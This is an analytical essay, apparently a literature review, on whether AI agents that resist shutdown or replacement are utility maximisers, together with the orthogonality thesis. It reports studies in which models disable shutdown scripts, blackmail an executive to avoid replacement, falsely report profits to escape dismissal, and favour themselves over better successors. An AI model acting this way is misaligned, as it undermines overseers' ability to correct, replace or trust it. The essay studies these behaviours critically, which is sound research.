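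The bias towards later choices explains why staying on did so well in the small case. If the agent had to commit immediately to making paperclips or shutting down, the odds would be even. It gains only because it can wait and choose the best of three. But having more choices later is different from surviving, since an agent that lets the company turn it off overnight for an upgrade may have more choices the next day than one that refuses.

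Gallow responded to critics of these results by suggesting that they challenge how he spreads probability over desires. That assumption is hard to defend for a language model, because training makes some goals much more likely than others. This could make resistance to shutdown more or less likely. A model trained to be helpful might resist shutdown to finish a task, or it might treat shutting down on request as part of being helpful.

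A reason to survive may also be weak. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states that seek power without destroying all their competitors. An agent could similarly prefer to stay switched on, but not strongly enough to disobey anyone.

### From survival back to a goal

Even if these objections fail and every utility maximiser with a long-term goal resists shutdown, it would not follow that every agent that resists shutdown is a utility maximiser. The resistance could have another cause. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when a fox approaches, but nobody would infer from this that it has calculated the expected utility of rolling up.

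How bad the mistake is depends on what "utility maximiser" means. In the representation sense, the conclusion is true but uninformative, because it is equally true of an agent that accepts being shut down. In the calculation sense, resistance is evidence only to the extent that other mechanisms rarely produce it. In the steering sense, one objection is weak evidence, and an observer would need to see whether the agent keeps finding new ways to keep running as circumstances change.

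A language model could object to a shutdown without maximising anything. It learned to write from human text, which is full of people who fear death and fictional computers that plead for their lives, so it may just be continuing a familiar scene. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) interprets the behaviour in recent shutdown tests as instrumental convergence, but also reports another suggestion from the researchers who ran some of the tests. Developers often reward models for correct final answers in mathematics and coding, which may teach the models to work around anything that gets in the way. A model with that habit might disable a shutdown script without considering what shutdown would mean for its goals.

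The prompt may also tell the agent to keep running until the order is complete, in which case it objects simply out of obedience. Or the objection might come from the model's self-conception, meaning what it takes "I" to refer to. A persona that identifies with the running process might treat the end of that process as death, whereas one that identifies with its goal might be content for another copy to take over. A persona might instead object out of a virtue such as conscientiousness, because a customer is waiting for paperclips. It would presumably stop objecting once somebody else agreed to fill the order.

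We can put rough numbers on how much resistance tells us. Suppose that 10% of agents are maximisers in the calculation sense, that 90% of maximisers resist shutdown, and that 30% of other agents do. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(maximiser | resists) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

Out of 1,000 agents, 90 maximisers and 270 others would resist. Resistance therefore raises the probability that an agent is a maximiser from 10% to 25%, but most agents that resist are not maximisers.

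These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the other agents resist. If 80% of them do, perhaps because they all learned from the same novels, the probability rises only from 10% to about 11%, whereas if 5% do, it rises to 67%. Researchers therefore need a rough idea of how often a mere imitator would resist before they draw conclusions from a model's resistance.

On the original numbers, compliance would be stronger evidence against an agent being a maximiser than resistance would be for it. Only 10 of the 640 agents that comply, less than 2%, would be maximisers. But fewer than 90% of maximisers may resist. A maximiser that expected a copy to finish its work, or thought resistance would fail, might comply as readily as any other agent.

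### A survival rule that no utility function fits

Some drives to survive are incompatible with maximising expected utility. Imagine an agent that refuses any option with more than a 1% chance of shutdown and otherwise takes the option with the highest expected payoff. Offer it a choice between these two options:

- A: a payoff of 10 for certain, with no risk of shutdown.
- B: an expected payoff of 100, with a 2% risk of shutdown.

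The agent chooses A, because B's risk of shutdown is over the limit. Now suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the agent gets the option it has chosen or a payoff of 0 with no risk. Choosing A then has an expected payoff of 5 and still carries no risk. Choosing B has an expected payoff of 50, and its risk of shutdown falls to 1%, which the rule allows, so the agent chooses B.

This breaks the independence axiom, because the coin toss changed both options in the same way and yet reversed the agent's preference. If a utility function u represented these choices, we would need u(A) > u(B) for the first choice, where u(A) and u(B) are the expected utilities of the two options. For the second choice we would need

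½u(A) + ½u(0) < ½u(B) + ½u(0),

which means that u(A) < u(B). No function satisfies both. Somebody could rescue the utility function by making the total risk of each option part of its outcome, but that is the manoeuvre Shah objected to, in which the function is rewritten to fit whatever the agent does.

A utility maximiser that wanted to survive would instead weigh the risk of shutdown against the payoff. If it counted shutdown as a loss of 1,000, the 2% risk in option B would lower B's expected utility by 20, to 80. It would therefore choose B over a certain 10. The agent with the 1% limit refuses B however large the payoff becomes. It looks more attached to survival than the maximiser, but no utility function over payoffs and shutdown can represent its choices.

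The limit isn't a good way to survive either, since an agent that takes a hundred options in a row, each with a 1% risk, has about a 63% chance of shutting down at some point. The agent can also be exploited. Suppose it starts with the coin toss for A. A trader charges it a cent to switch to the coin toss for B, waits for the coin to land, and on heads charges it another cent to switch from B back to A. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up worse off than if it had never traded. An agent that foresaw this could avoid the loss by refusing to switch, but it would then need more than its simple rule.

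### Long tasks and steady targets

That vulnerability suggests a better argument for the inference. Perhaps simple survival rules and reflexes are common only in weak agents, and an agent that can complete long and difficult tasks must be closer to a maximiser.

Suppose the paperclip order takes six weeks. During that time the supplier goes bankrupt, a machine breaks down, and the customer changes the size. Nobody could plan for all this in advance. To finish the order, the agent has to notice each problem, work around it, and keep pursuing the same target instead of switching to a new one. An observer could fairly say that the agent wants the order filled, whatever is going on inside it.

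An agent with this ability might treat a shutdown as another problem to work around. An observer could then learn more from its resistance than from a single plea. If the agent first argues with the operator, then moves its work to another machine, and then asks a colleague to restart it, a reflex or a half-remembered story becomes a less likely explanation. On this view, competence at long tasks comes with steering, and training gradually removes the inconsistencies that hurt performance and separate steering from maximising.

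Defenders of the argument don't claim that the agent will steer towards the target its developers chose. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans acquired desires for things like food, sex and friendship, and later invented contraception. An agent trained to fill orders might likewise acquire aims that happened to correlate with filling orders during training.

This is a good argument for expecting capable agents to steer toward a target. It is weaker on where the target comes from and how long it lasts. A model can plan well for making paperclips on Monday because its prompt mentions paperclips, and equally well for making staples on Tuesday because the company has edited a line of that prompt. The worry about survival depends on the agent defending its target against such an edit, and skill at long tasks does not by itself imply that it would.

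### Fixed goals and inconsistent errors

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a related doubt in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). Much writing about advanced AI assumes that an agent's abilities sit inside what the post calls a wrapper, an outermost process that has one final goal and selects which abilities to use to pursue it. Nothing inside the wrapper can change the goal. According to nostalgebraist, an agent succeeds because of its abilities. It wins at chess because it is good at chess, and a final goal of making paperclips would not help it choose a move.

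Humans appear to lack such a wrapper. They plan across many areas of life, but their goals change over the years, often with their approval, and they still became far more capable than other apes. They also have a strong drive to survive, which makes them a counterexample to inferring a fixed goal from self-preservation.

The post distinguishes fixed preferences from consistent ones. An agent could rank every outcome consistently today and rank them all differently next month, so even if training removes inconsistency, it does not necessarily fix a goal in place. Omohundro's argument has a similar gap, because it explains why an agent with a fixed goal would protect it but not how the agent came to have one. One commenter on the post proposes that learning systems end up with a mix of goals that depends on the situation and shifts as they encounter new situations.

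Experiments can at least test whether models pursue steady targets when they go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did so by splitting models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the company asks for 100 boxes of paperclips. An agent that always delivers 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. An agent that delivers 80 half the time and 100 the other half also averages 90, but its mean squared error is 200, half from bias and half from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. An agent that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

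The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

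Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

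These results count against the idea that today's models fail mainly by pursuing a wrong goal consistently, but they do less to weaken the argument about long tasks. Error-incoherence measures only the make-up of the remaining errors, and the larger models made fewer errors overall. An agent that fills 99 orders out of 100 and fails unpredictably on the other is still pursuing its goal effectively. The tasks also had clear correct answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They worry that where there is such a mismatch, bias would come to account for most of the error as models improve.

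Much depends on whether agents learn to correct their mistakes faster than longer tasks add new ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent in a factory can't usually undo its actions and average over several attempts, but it can check its work, and the researchers expect other error correction to help as well. Larger reasoning budgets improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

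In one of the study's examples, Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about its own disconnection. It responded differently in nearly every sample, so a single answer would have been weak evidence of a settled attitude to shutdown.

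## Why language models sometimes resist shutdown or replacement

Since 2025, several groups have repeatedly tested how models respond to shutdown or replacement. In some tests the models could operate a computer, and in others they only chose between written options. Each group varied a different factor, such as the wording of the instructions, the role the model played or what it had learned to call "I". If changing a factor makes resistance appear or disappear, that factor is probably part of the cause.

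### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple maths problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the machine would shut down when they requested the next problem. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown and carried on in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt did not mention allowing a shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt included an instruction to allow one.

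The prompt that told the models to allow the shutdown also told them to keep working until they received a message that they were done. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), both at Google DeepMind, argued that it was unclear which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came first, even with problems left to solve, the models they tested stopped interfering with it.

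Palisade later extended its tests to 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. The wording of the instruction still affected the results, and models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message. But some models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in one case 97% of the time, which is hard to explain by ambiguity in the instruction.

A utility maximiser in the calculation sense might resist shutdown, and so might a model whose training had given it a habit of finishing tasks. If the shutdown came when no work remained, a model that valued staying on would still have a reason to resist, but a model with only the habit would not.

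Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is evidence against the models they tested having a standing wish to survive, since adding one sentence about priorities should not remove such a wish. The models could still be maximisers whose final goal is to follow instructions, because the added sentence changes what following instructions requires.

### Threats in the prompt

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and that he had a secret he would not want exposed. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

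In that version, the company's plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's prompt, so the researchers tested the goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. The goal conflict could lead to harmful behaviour even when nobody planned to replace the model. The threat of replacement alone also led most models to attempt blackmail in some runs, even though the successor shared their goal.

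An agent protecting its goal might well behave badly in the first case. It has much less reason to in the second, because a more capable successor with the same goal would probably serve that goal better. A maximiser might still behave badly because it distrusts the successor, but the behaviour also resembles a familiar story about an employee about to lose his job.

Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it less likely that the models were just playing along with a story they recognised as fiction. However, the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

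In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models report a company's finances for five successive years, after warning them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported correctly for the two profitable years. In the last of the three years of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3-235B did so in two. The profitable years are an imperfect control because the models had no losses to conceal. A comparison with losses but no threat of dismissal would show whether the models were protecting themselves or trying to please the board.

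Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 dilemmas in which a model could behave ethically and risk shutdown, or protect itself and harm others. They asked 20 models for two trains of thought, a "superficial" one for users and an "inner" one that would stay hidden, each ending in a choice. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Grok-4 did so in 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed below 3% in both and refused about a third of the cases.

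Lu and colleagues interpret the inner thoughts as an attempt to reveal what guides a model. But prompting a model for a public thought and a secret one practically encourages it to write a character with something to hide. One version of Qwen3-30B did the reverse, choosing harm in 25.3% of its superficial thoughts and only 1.3% of its inner ones. It is hard to see why its hidden motives would be so much better than the ones it displayed.

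### Calling it a game

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model a task, but in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models in a simulated world without giving them a goal. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Moving uses energy and food restores it. The researchers told each model in its prompt that it would die if its energy ran out, and that it could share energy with other agents or kill them and take theirs.

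In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", the rate fell to 16.7%.

Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every rate they report is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials per condition. If that is right, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

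They suggest that the drop reflects a genuine survival instinct, since a model that was only playing a game should have attacked at least as often when told it was one. The original prompt may also have evoked a desperate struggle for survival, and the new sentence a friendlier story. The rules and payoffs were identical in both versions, so a utility function that counted only energy and survival within the simulation could not explain the change. A utility function that gave weight to real death but not to death in a game could explain it, if GPT-4o had taken the first version to be real.

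Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under either prompt. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials under the original prompt. If learning from human text gives models a survival instinct, as Masumori and Ikegami propose, it doesn't make them all act the same way.

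They also told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. With a safe route, all but one of the models complied every time. When the only route crossed poison that the prompt described as lethal, GPT-4o and three smaller models complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. But the agents that went ahead got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route. An agent that turned back may have done so because it expected to die before reaching the treasure, not because it valued its own survival.

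### Judging one's own replacement

Suppose the company asks the paperclip agent whether to replace it with a slightly better system. It recommends waiting, because switching systems is risky. That might be sound advice or self-interest. The company could test this by asking the same model again with the same figures, but telling it that it is the new system.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 23 models and 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario gave test scores for an incumbent and a candidate that was better on average, by up to five percentage points. They defined the self-preservation rate as

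SPR is the share of scenarios in which the model favours both keeping the incumbent when the model is the incumbent and replacing the incumbent when the model is the candidate.

A model would have a rate of zero if it always favoured the better scorer, or if it always treated the improvement as too small to justify switching. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It reached 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2, but was only 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models with high rates often invented drawbacks to switching when they were the incumbent, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the candidate. They did this most when the two systems had similar scores.

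To test whether a model simply favours whichever side it is on, Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model to judge the two systems as an outsider. The models' verdicts as the candidate consistently agreed with their verdicts as an outsider. In the models with the highest rates, the verdicts as the incumbent did not, so most of the inconsistency came from incumbents resisting replacement. A bias towards the model's own side should have distorted both roles, unless the outsider verdicts already favoured the candidate and left little room for bias on that side.

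Migliarini and colleagues say that a rational utility maximiser would give the same answer in both roles, but this is true only if its utility depends on how well the chosen system performs. A maximiser that valued its own operation would want to stay when it was the incumbent and to be installed when it was the candidate, so it would score 100%. The score therefore can't distinguish a consistently selfish agent from an inconsistent one.

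More reasoning generally lowered the rate. For gpt-oss-20b it fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, and for Qwen3-8B from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it. The results look more like a first reaction that reasoning corrects than a calculation about how to survive, which more reasoning should have helped. But the models may also have worked out what the researchers were testing. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, though this drop could be noise because its ordinary rate varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 14.9 points).

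In the standard version of Qwen3-30B, telling the model to accept replacement reduced the rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. Describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the incumbent reduced it only to 67.9%, and calling the candidate a competitor raised it to 81.4%. A similar effect appeared when models were identified by their own names and judged real systems on published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89% of the time, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores, so its low rate in the main test may reflect deference more than good judgement.

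In a further test, the incumbent was a known security risk, more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code. The rate rose in three of the six models and fell by 11 to 18 points in the other three, so the danger of staying in service had at least some influence on those three models' answers. These results give mixed support to Migliarini and colleagues' conclusion that the bias persists whatever is at stake.

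### What the model takes itself to be

If models see a successor from their own family as less of a threat, their resistance may depend on what they take "I" to mean. Two experiments tested how changing a model's beliefs about itself affected its preferences.

In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. GPT-4.1 then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having its reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. According to a summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), none of these preferences appeared in the training text. The effects were smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

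The training did not give GPT-4.1 a new task that required it to survive, so instrumental convergence is not an obvious explanation. Most characters in human writing who say they are conscious also prefer not to die, and a model that learns to present itself as such a character may acquire the rest of the personality. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 might already have had some aversion to ending and come to believe that shutdown was the kind of ending it disliked.

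Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five versions of each of five open-weight models to hold different conceptions of what they are. They fine-tuned each version on 1,200 short dialogues. One version learned that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. The others learned to identify with the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. A separate model checked that the dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

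The researchers then asked each version to approve or decline a change that would end one of these things, such as deleting the weights. They told it that the alternatives would do the job equally well and left the decision to it. In a second test, they proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights and passing its work to either an identical system or an unrelated one. The table shows the results, averaged over the five models. The two rejection columns give the change, in percentage points, in how often a model rejected the loss of whatever it had learned to call "I".

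| What "I" refers to | Change in rejection, as reported | Change in rejection, recalculated | Accepts shutdown if an identical system takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated system takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +18 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | +32 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | +43 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 0 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | −6 | 84% | 13% |
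| No training | – | – | 47% | 58% |

The table includes a recalculated column because Hao and Ho describe the reported figures as changes from the untrained models, but the rates they publish for each model do not match that description. The reported figures are much closer to the difference between each trained version and the average of the other four. Measured against the untrained models, the effect is still large for weights, the running process and the family, but it disappears for goals and preferences. The rate for preferences could not rise much, since the untrained models already rejected new preferences about 97% of the time. The baseline is also unreliable because one untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, refused to answer most of these questions.

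Resistance to losing the other things fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training did not make models more protective in general. For example, models that identified with their family became much more willing to let somebody delete their weights.

A model that identified with its weights usually accepted shutdown if another copy of those weights would keep running, and usually refused otherwise. A model that identified with the running process refused in both cases, because shutdown would end that process.

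We would expect this if the models already had some tendency to avoid their own end and had learned from the training what would count as one. In this way, their choices resemble practical reasoning from a desire and a belief. But an agent that valued only some outcome in the world would have no reason to protect a particular set of weights if a replacement would achieve that outcome equally well. The results therefore don't suggest that these models resisted for instrumental reasons, and Hao and Ho draw a similar conclusion. A model that predicts how a character with a given identity would respond could produce the same pattern without wanting anything.

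Hao and Ho also asked whether models would approve an extra copy of themselves that served no purpose. The untrained models approved 15% of the time on average, compared with 42% to 53% for the versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once. Gemma was an exception, approving 69% of the time before training and no more than 12% after any of the five kinds of training.

In another test, the models decided how to configure their own successors. In 96% of responses, untrained models chose a successor that took instructions from the operator. In 43% to 48% of responses, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a successor trained to see itself as their continuation. The scenario leaves the choice to the model and contains no operator instruction about it, although Hao and Ho describe these models as going against one.

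The researchers also argue that models pass on their own identity in order to continue themselves. Most trained models did keep their own goal or preferences in a successor when given the choice. But when the researchers asked three of the five models about a successor to an unrelated system, the trained versions made almost the same choices. The models may just have favoured making any system's successor resemble its predecessor.

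The models made all of these choices in writing, without tools, and nobody had ordered them to accept anything. Declining a proposal when asked for a decision is very different from interfering with a shutdown. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Character

Developers may also make a model more resistant by trying to give it a good character. Some write a document of principles, called a constitution, and have a model criticise and revise its own answers to fit it. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) used this method with three constitutions in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. The first drew on Aristotle's account of virtue and encouraged honesty, justice, the pursuit of excellence and a sense of dignity. The second described an agent that accepts human authority over its goals, and the third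 gave general principles for being helpful and harmless.

Del Pinal and colleagues first asked whether models would endorse statements on topics such as gaining power, improving themselves and escaping human oversight. Models based on the small Mistral-7B endorsed the riskier position significantly more often when trained on the virtue constitution than on either of the others. The researchers then put larger models in 240 workplace scenarios. In each, the model read staff emails announcing a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it with a better model, change its goals or require approval for its actions. Models trained on the virtue constitution acted against the decision more often than those trained on the subordination constitution.

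"Acting against" covered everything from asking the company to reconsider to blackmail, so a higher score does not necessarily mean worse behaviour. Even a conscientious employee might ask why the company was replacing her. The virtue constitution openly valued autonomy and self-worth, so it is less surprising that models trained on it resisted replacement. The tests also measured many other traits, and the overall result does not show how much of the difference came from resistance to replacement.

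The subordinate models, however, were more willing to help users with harmful requests, presumably because they had learned to defer to people whatever the request.

A virtuous agent and a maximiser would resist for different reasons. Del Pinal and colleagues expect a virtuous agent to object mainly to arbitrary interference, so a good explanation should persuade it. A maximiser whose goal was under threat would have the same reason to resist however good the explanation was. In a second set of tests, a user pressed the model over several messages to give up some control, giving reasons that ranged from arbitrary to fairly well justified. Virtue-trained models resisted more in these tests too. Comparing their responses to good and bad reasons would help to show whether they were resisting as virtuous agents or as maximisers.

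There is also some evidence for character inside the networks. Lu and colleagues found a persona vector for self-preservation, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to that trait. The vector correlated with harmful choices in their dilemmas, and adjusting it influenced those choices. This suggests that the trait affects behaviour, but a trait can do so without any calculation of expected utility, as shyness does in people.

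### How strong the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of that property, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would generalise to the real world.

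The review was published in October 2026 but searched for studies only up to August 2025, so it does not assess the experiments on role, self-conception and virtue. It probably includes too many striking results, because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence. They point out that even these studies supported only a weak verdict.

One of their criteria is whether a test could be measuring some other property by mistake, which is the main difficulty in using any of these experiments as evidence for a utility maximiser. Palisade's explicit instructions rule out ambiguity better than most designs, but a habit of finishing tasks would explain the remaining interference as well as utility maximisation would. The bias in the two-role benchmark fits a maximiser that values its own operation, but that account does not easily explain why reasoning usually makes the bias smaller. Hao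 and Ho's models come closest to acting on a belief and a desire together, but they protected things that an agent concerned only with its goal would not need to protect.

More realistic tests would help. However, Uuk and colleagues note that researchers cannot responsibly recreate the most dangerous situations, so the evidence about them could remain weak even if the danger is real.

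## Whether an agent's goals can change while its beliefs stay the same

A simple planning program's goals can change while its beliefs stay the same. For example, a program that looks for fruit might store its beliefs in a table of what it expects from each of two actions, and its goal in a separate rule that gives it 1 point for an apple and nothing for a pear.

| Action | Chance of finding an apple | Chance of finding a pear |
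|---|---|---|
| Go east | 90% | 5% |
| Go west | 10% | 80% |

Going east has an expected reward of 0.9 and going west has 0.1, so the program goes east. An engineer then changes the rule to give 1 point for a pear and nothing for an apple. The expected rewards become 0.05 for east and 0.8 for west, so the program goes west. Its table hasn't changed, so its beliefs about where the fruit is are the same.

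This design fits the Humean view of motivation, which holds that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. A belief that there are apples to the east leads an agent east only if it wants apples, and it can stop wanting them without changing that belief. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky applies Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to machines. A person can tell whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors, and, similarly, an agent can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce without asking whether paperclips are worth having. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that this reasoning is strong for an agent's final goal but weak for how the agent pursues it.

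Most of the dispute concerns agents whose design is less tidy than the fruit program's.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which may seem to answer the question. Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or become very intelligent without ever acquiring them.

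Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must accept that for some goal nobody could ever build an efficient agent, not even a society that badly wanted to and had a million years and huge resources.

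Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any achievable goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, beyond whatever difficulty the goal itself involves. He asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them at least as well. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent that made paperclips had to be slightly less intelligent so that it wouldn't notice its goal was pointless.

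An agent's beliefs restrict which goals it can have. If the engineer rewarded the fruit program for oranges, the program couldn't use its table to pursue them, because the table has no column for oranges. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* describes a worm with 302 neurons that avoids places that are too hot or cold but can't want a job, since it has no concept of one. The post concludes that this refutes the orthogonality thesis for any goal that an agent represents internally. One commenter replies that the strong form of the thesis already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute, which can reasonably include goals that are hard to grasp. Bostrom's exception for simple systems also covers the worm.

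Both forms of the thesis are about which agents could exist, not what happens inside an agent when somebody changes its goal. Even if every combination of goals and intelligence is possible, changing one agent's goal might require changing other parts of it. Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely "in any dynamical sense". He regards swapping goals as trivial if the designers gave the agent a separate utility function, but points out that neural networks and humans don't have one. Yudkowsky likewise says that the thesis does not apply to every architecture.

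The thesis also concerns intelligence, and two equally intelligent agents can have quite different beliefs. It therefore implies that a staple-making agent as intelligent as the paperclip agent could exist, but not that retraining would produce it or that it would share the paperclip agent's beliefs. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a similar leap in arguments about risk, from the claim that intelligence and motivation could vary independently to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them.

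### When learning changes a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. An agent with general intelligence can also step outside a task and consider what matters, as when an adult playing chess with a child decides to let the child win. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that an agent with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them.

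Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a program suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but that it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

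A defender can reply that even if the program has that thought, it needs some standard for judging other goals, and the obvious one is the goal it already has. The program might therefore refuse to change for the same reason as Omohundro's chess-playing robot. Yudkowsky compares such an agent to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

Müller and Cannon anticipate the replies that no goal is really better than another, and that an agent might see that its goal is wrong but feel no inclination to change it. They think either reply would need its own argument. Bostrom tries to avoid having to make such an argument by allowing that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent. He says an agent could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them and still plan superbly. Nobody has shown whether planning can get that good without that faculty.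 People sometimes change their goals after thinking about them, so the separation between goals and beliefs is not universal.

An agent could also change its goal because it benefits from the change, like Bostrom's agent that takes up promise-keeping to win trust. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a gunman with a scanner that reads utility functions, who will kill you and destroy everything you value unless you change yours. They argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its present one better. This is likely only when the agent cares how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe what it wants. Since a more intelligent agent would see more such opportunities, its goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

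Miller and colleagues call this a violation of strong orthogonality, but they distinguish strong from weak orthogonality differently than Yudkowsky does. Their strong thesis is that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any environment, and their weak thesis is only that each pairing is compatible with some environment.

In both papers, an agent's beliefs influence its goals. The story that opens the paper by Miller and colleagues also contains an example of the reverse. A paperclip-making AI fears that its programmers will turn it off, so it rewrites itself to care about them as well, and later about humanity. After becoming superintelligent, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will restore the old goal, and perhaps planted false memories to conceal it. It uses considerable computing power to look for this mechanism, which an AI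 that still cared only about paperclips would not have had the same reason to do. The new goal changed what the AI tried to find out, though it did not directly change what the AI believed.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor argues in her obliqueness thesis that agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs and values. The name places her view between "orthogonal", where an agent's goals stay the same as it gets smarter, and "diagonal", where all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. Taylor thinks that increasing intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making every agent's values converge.

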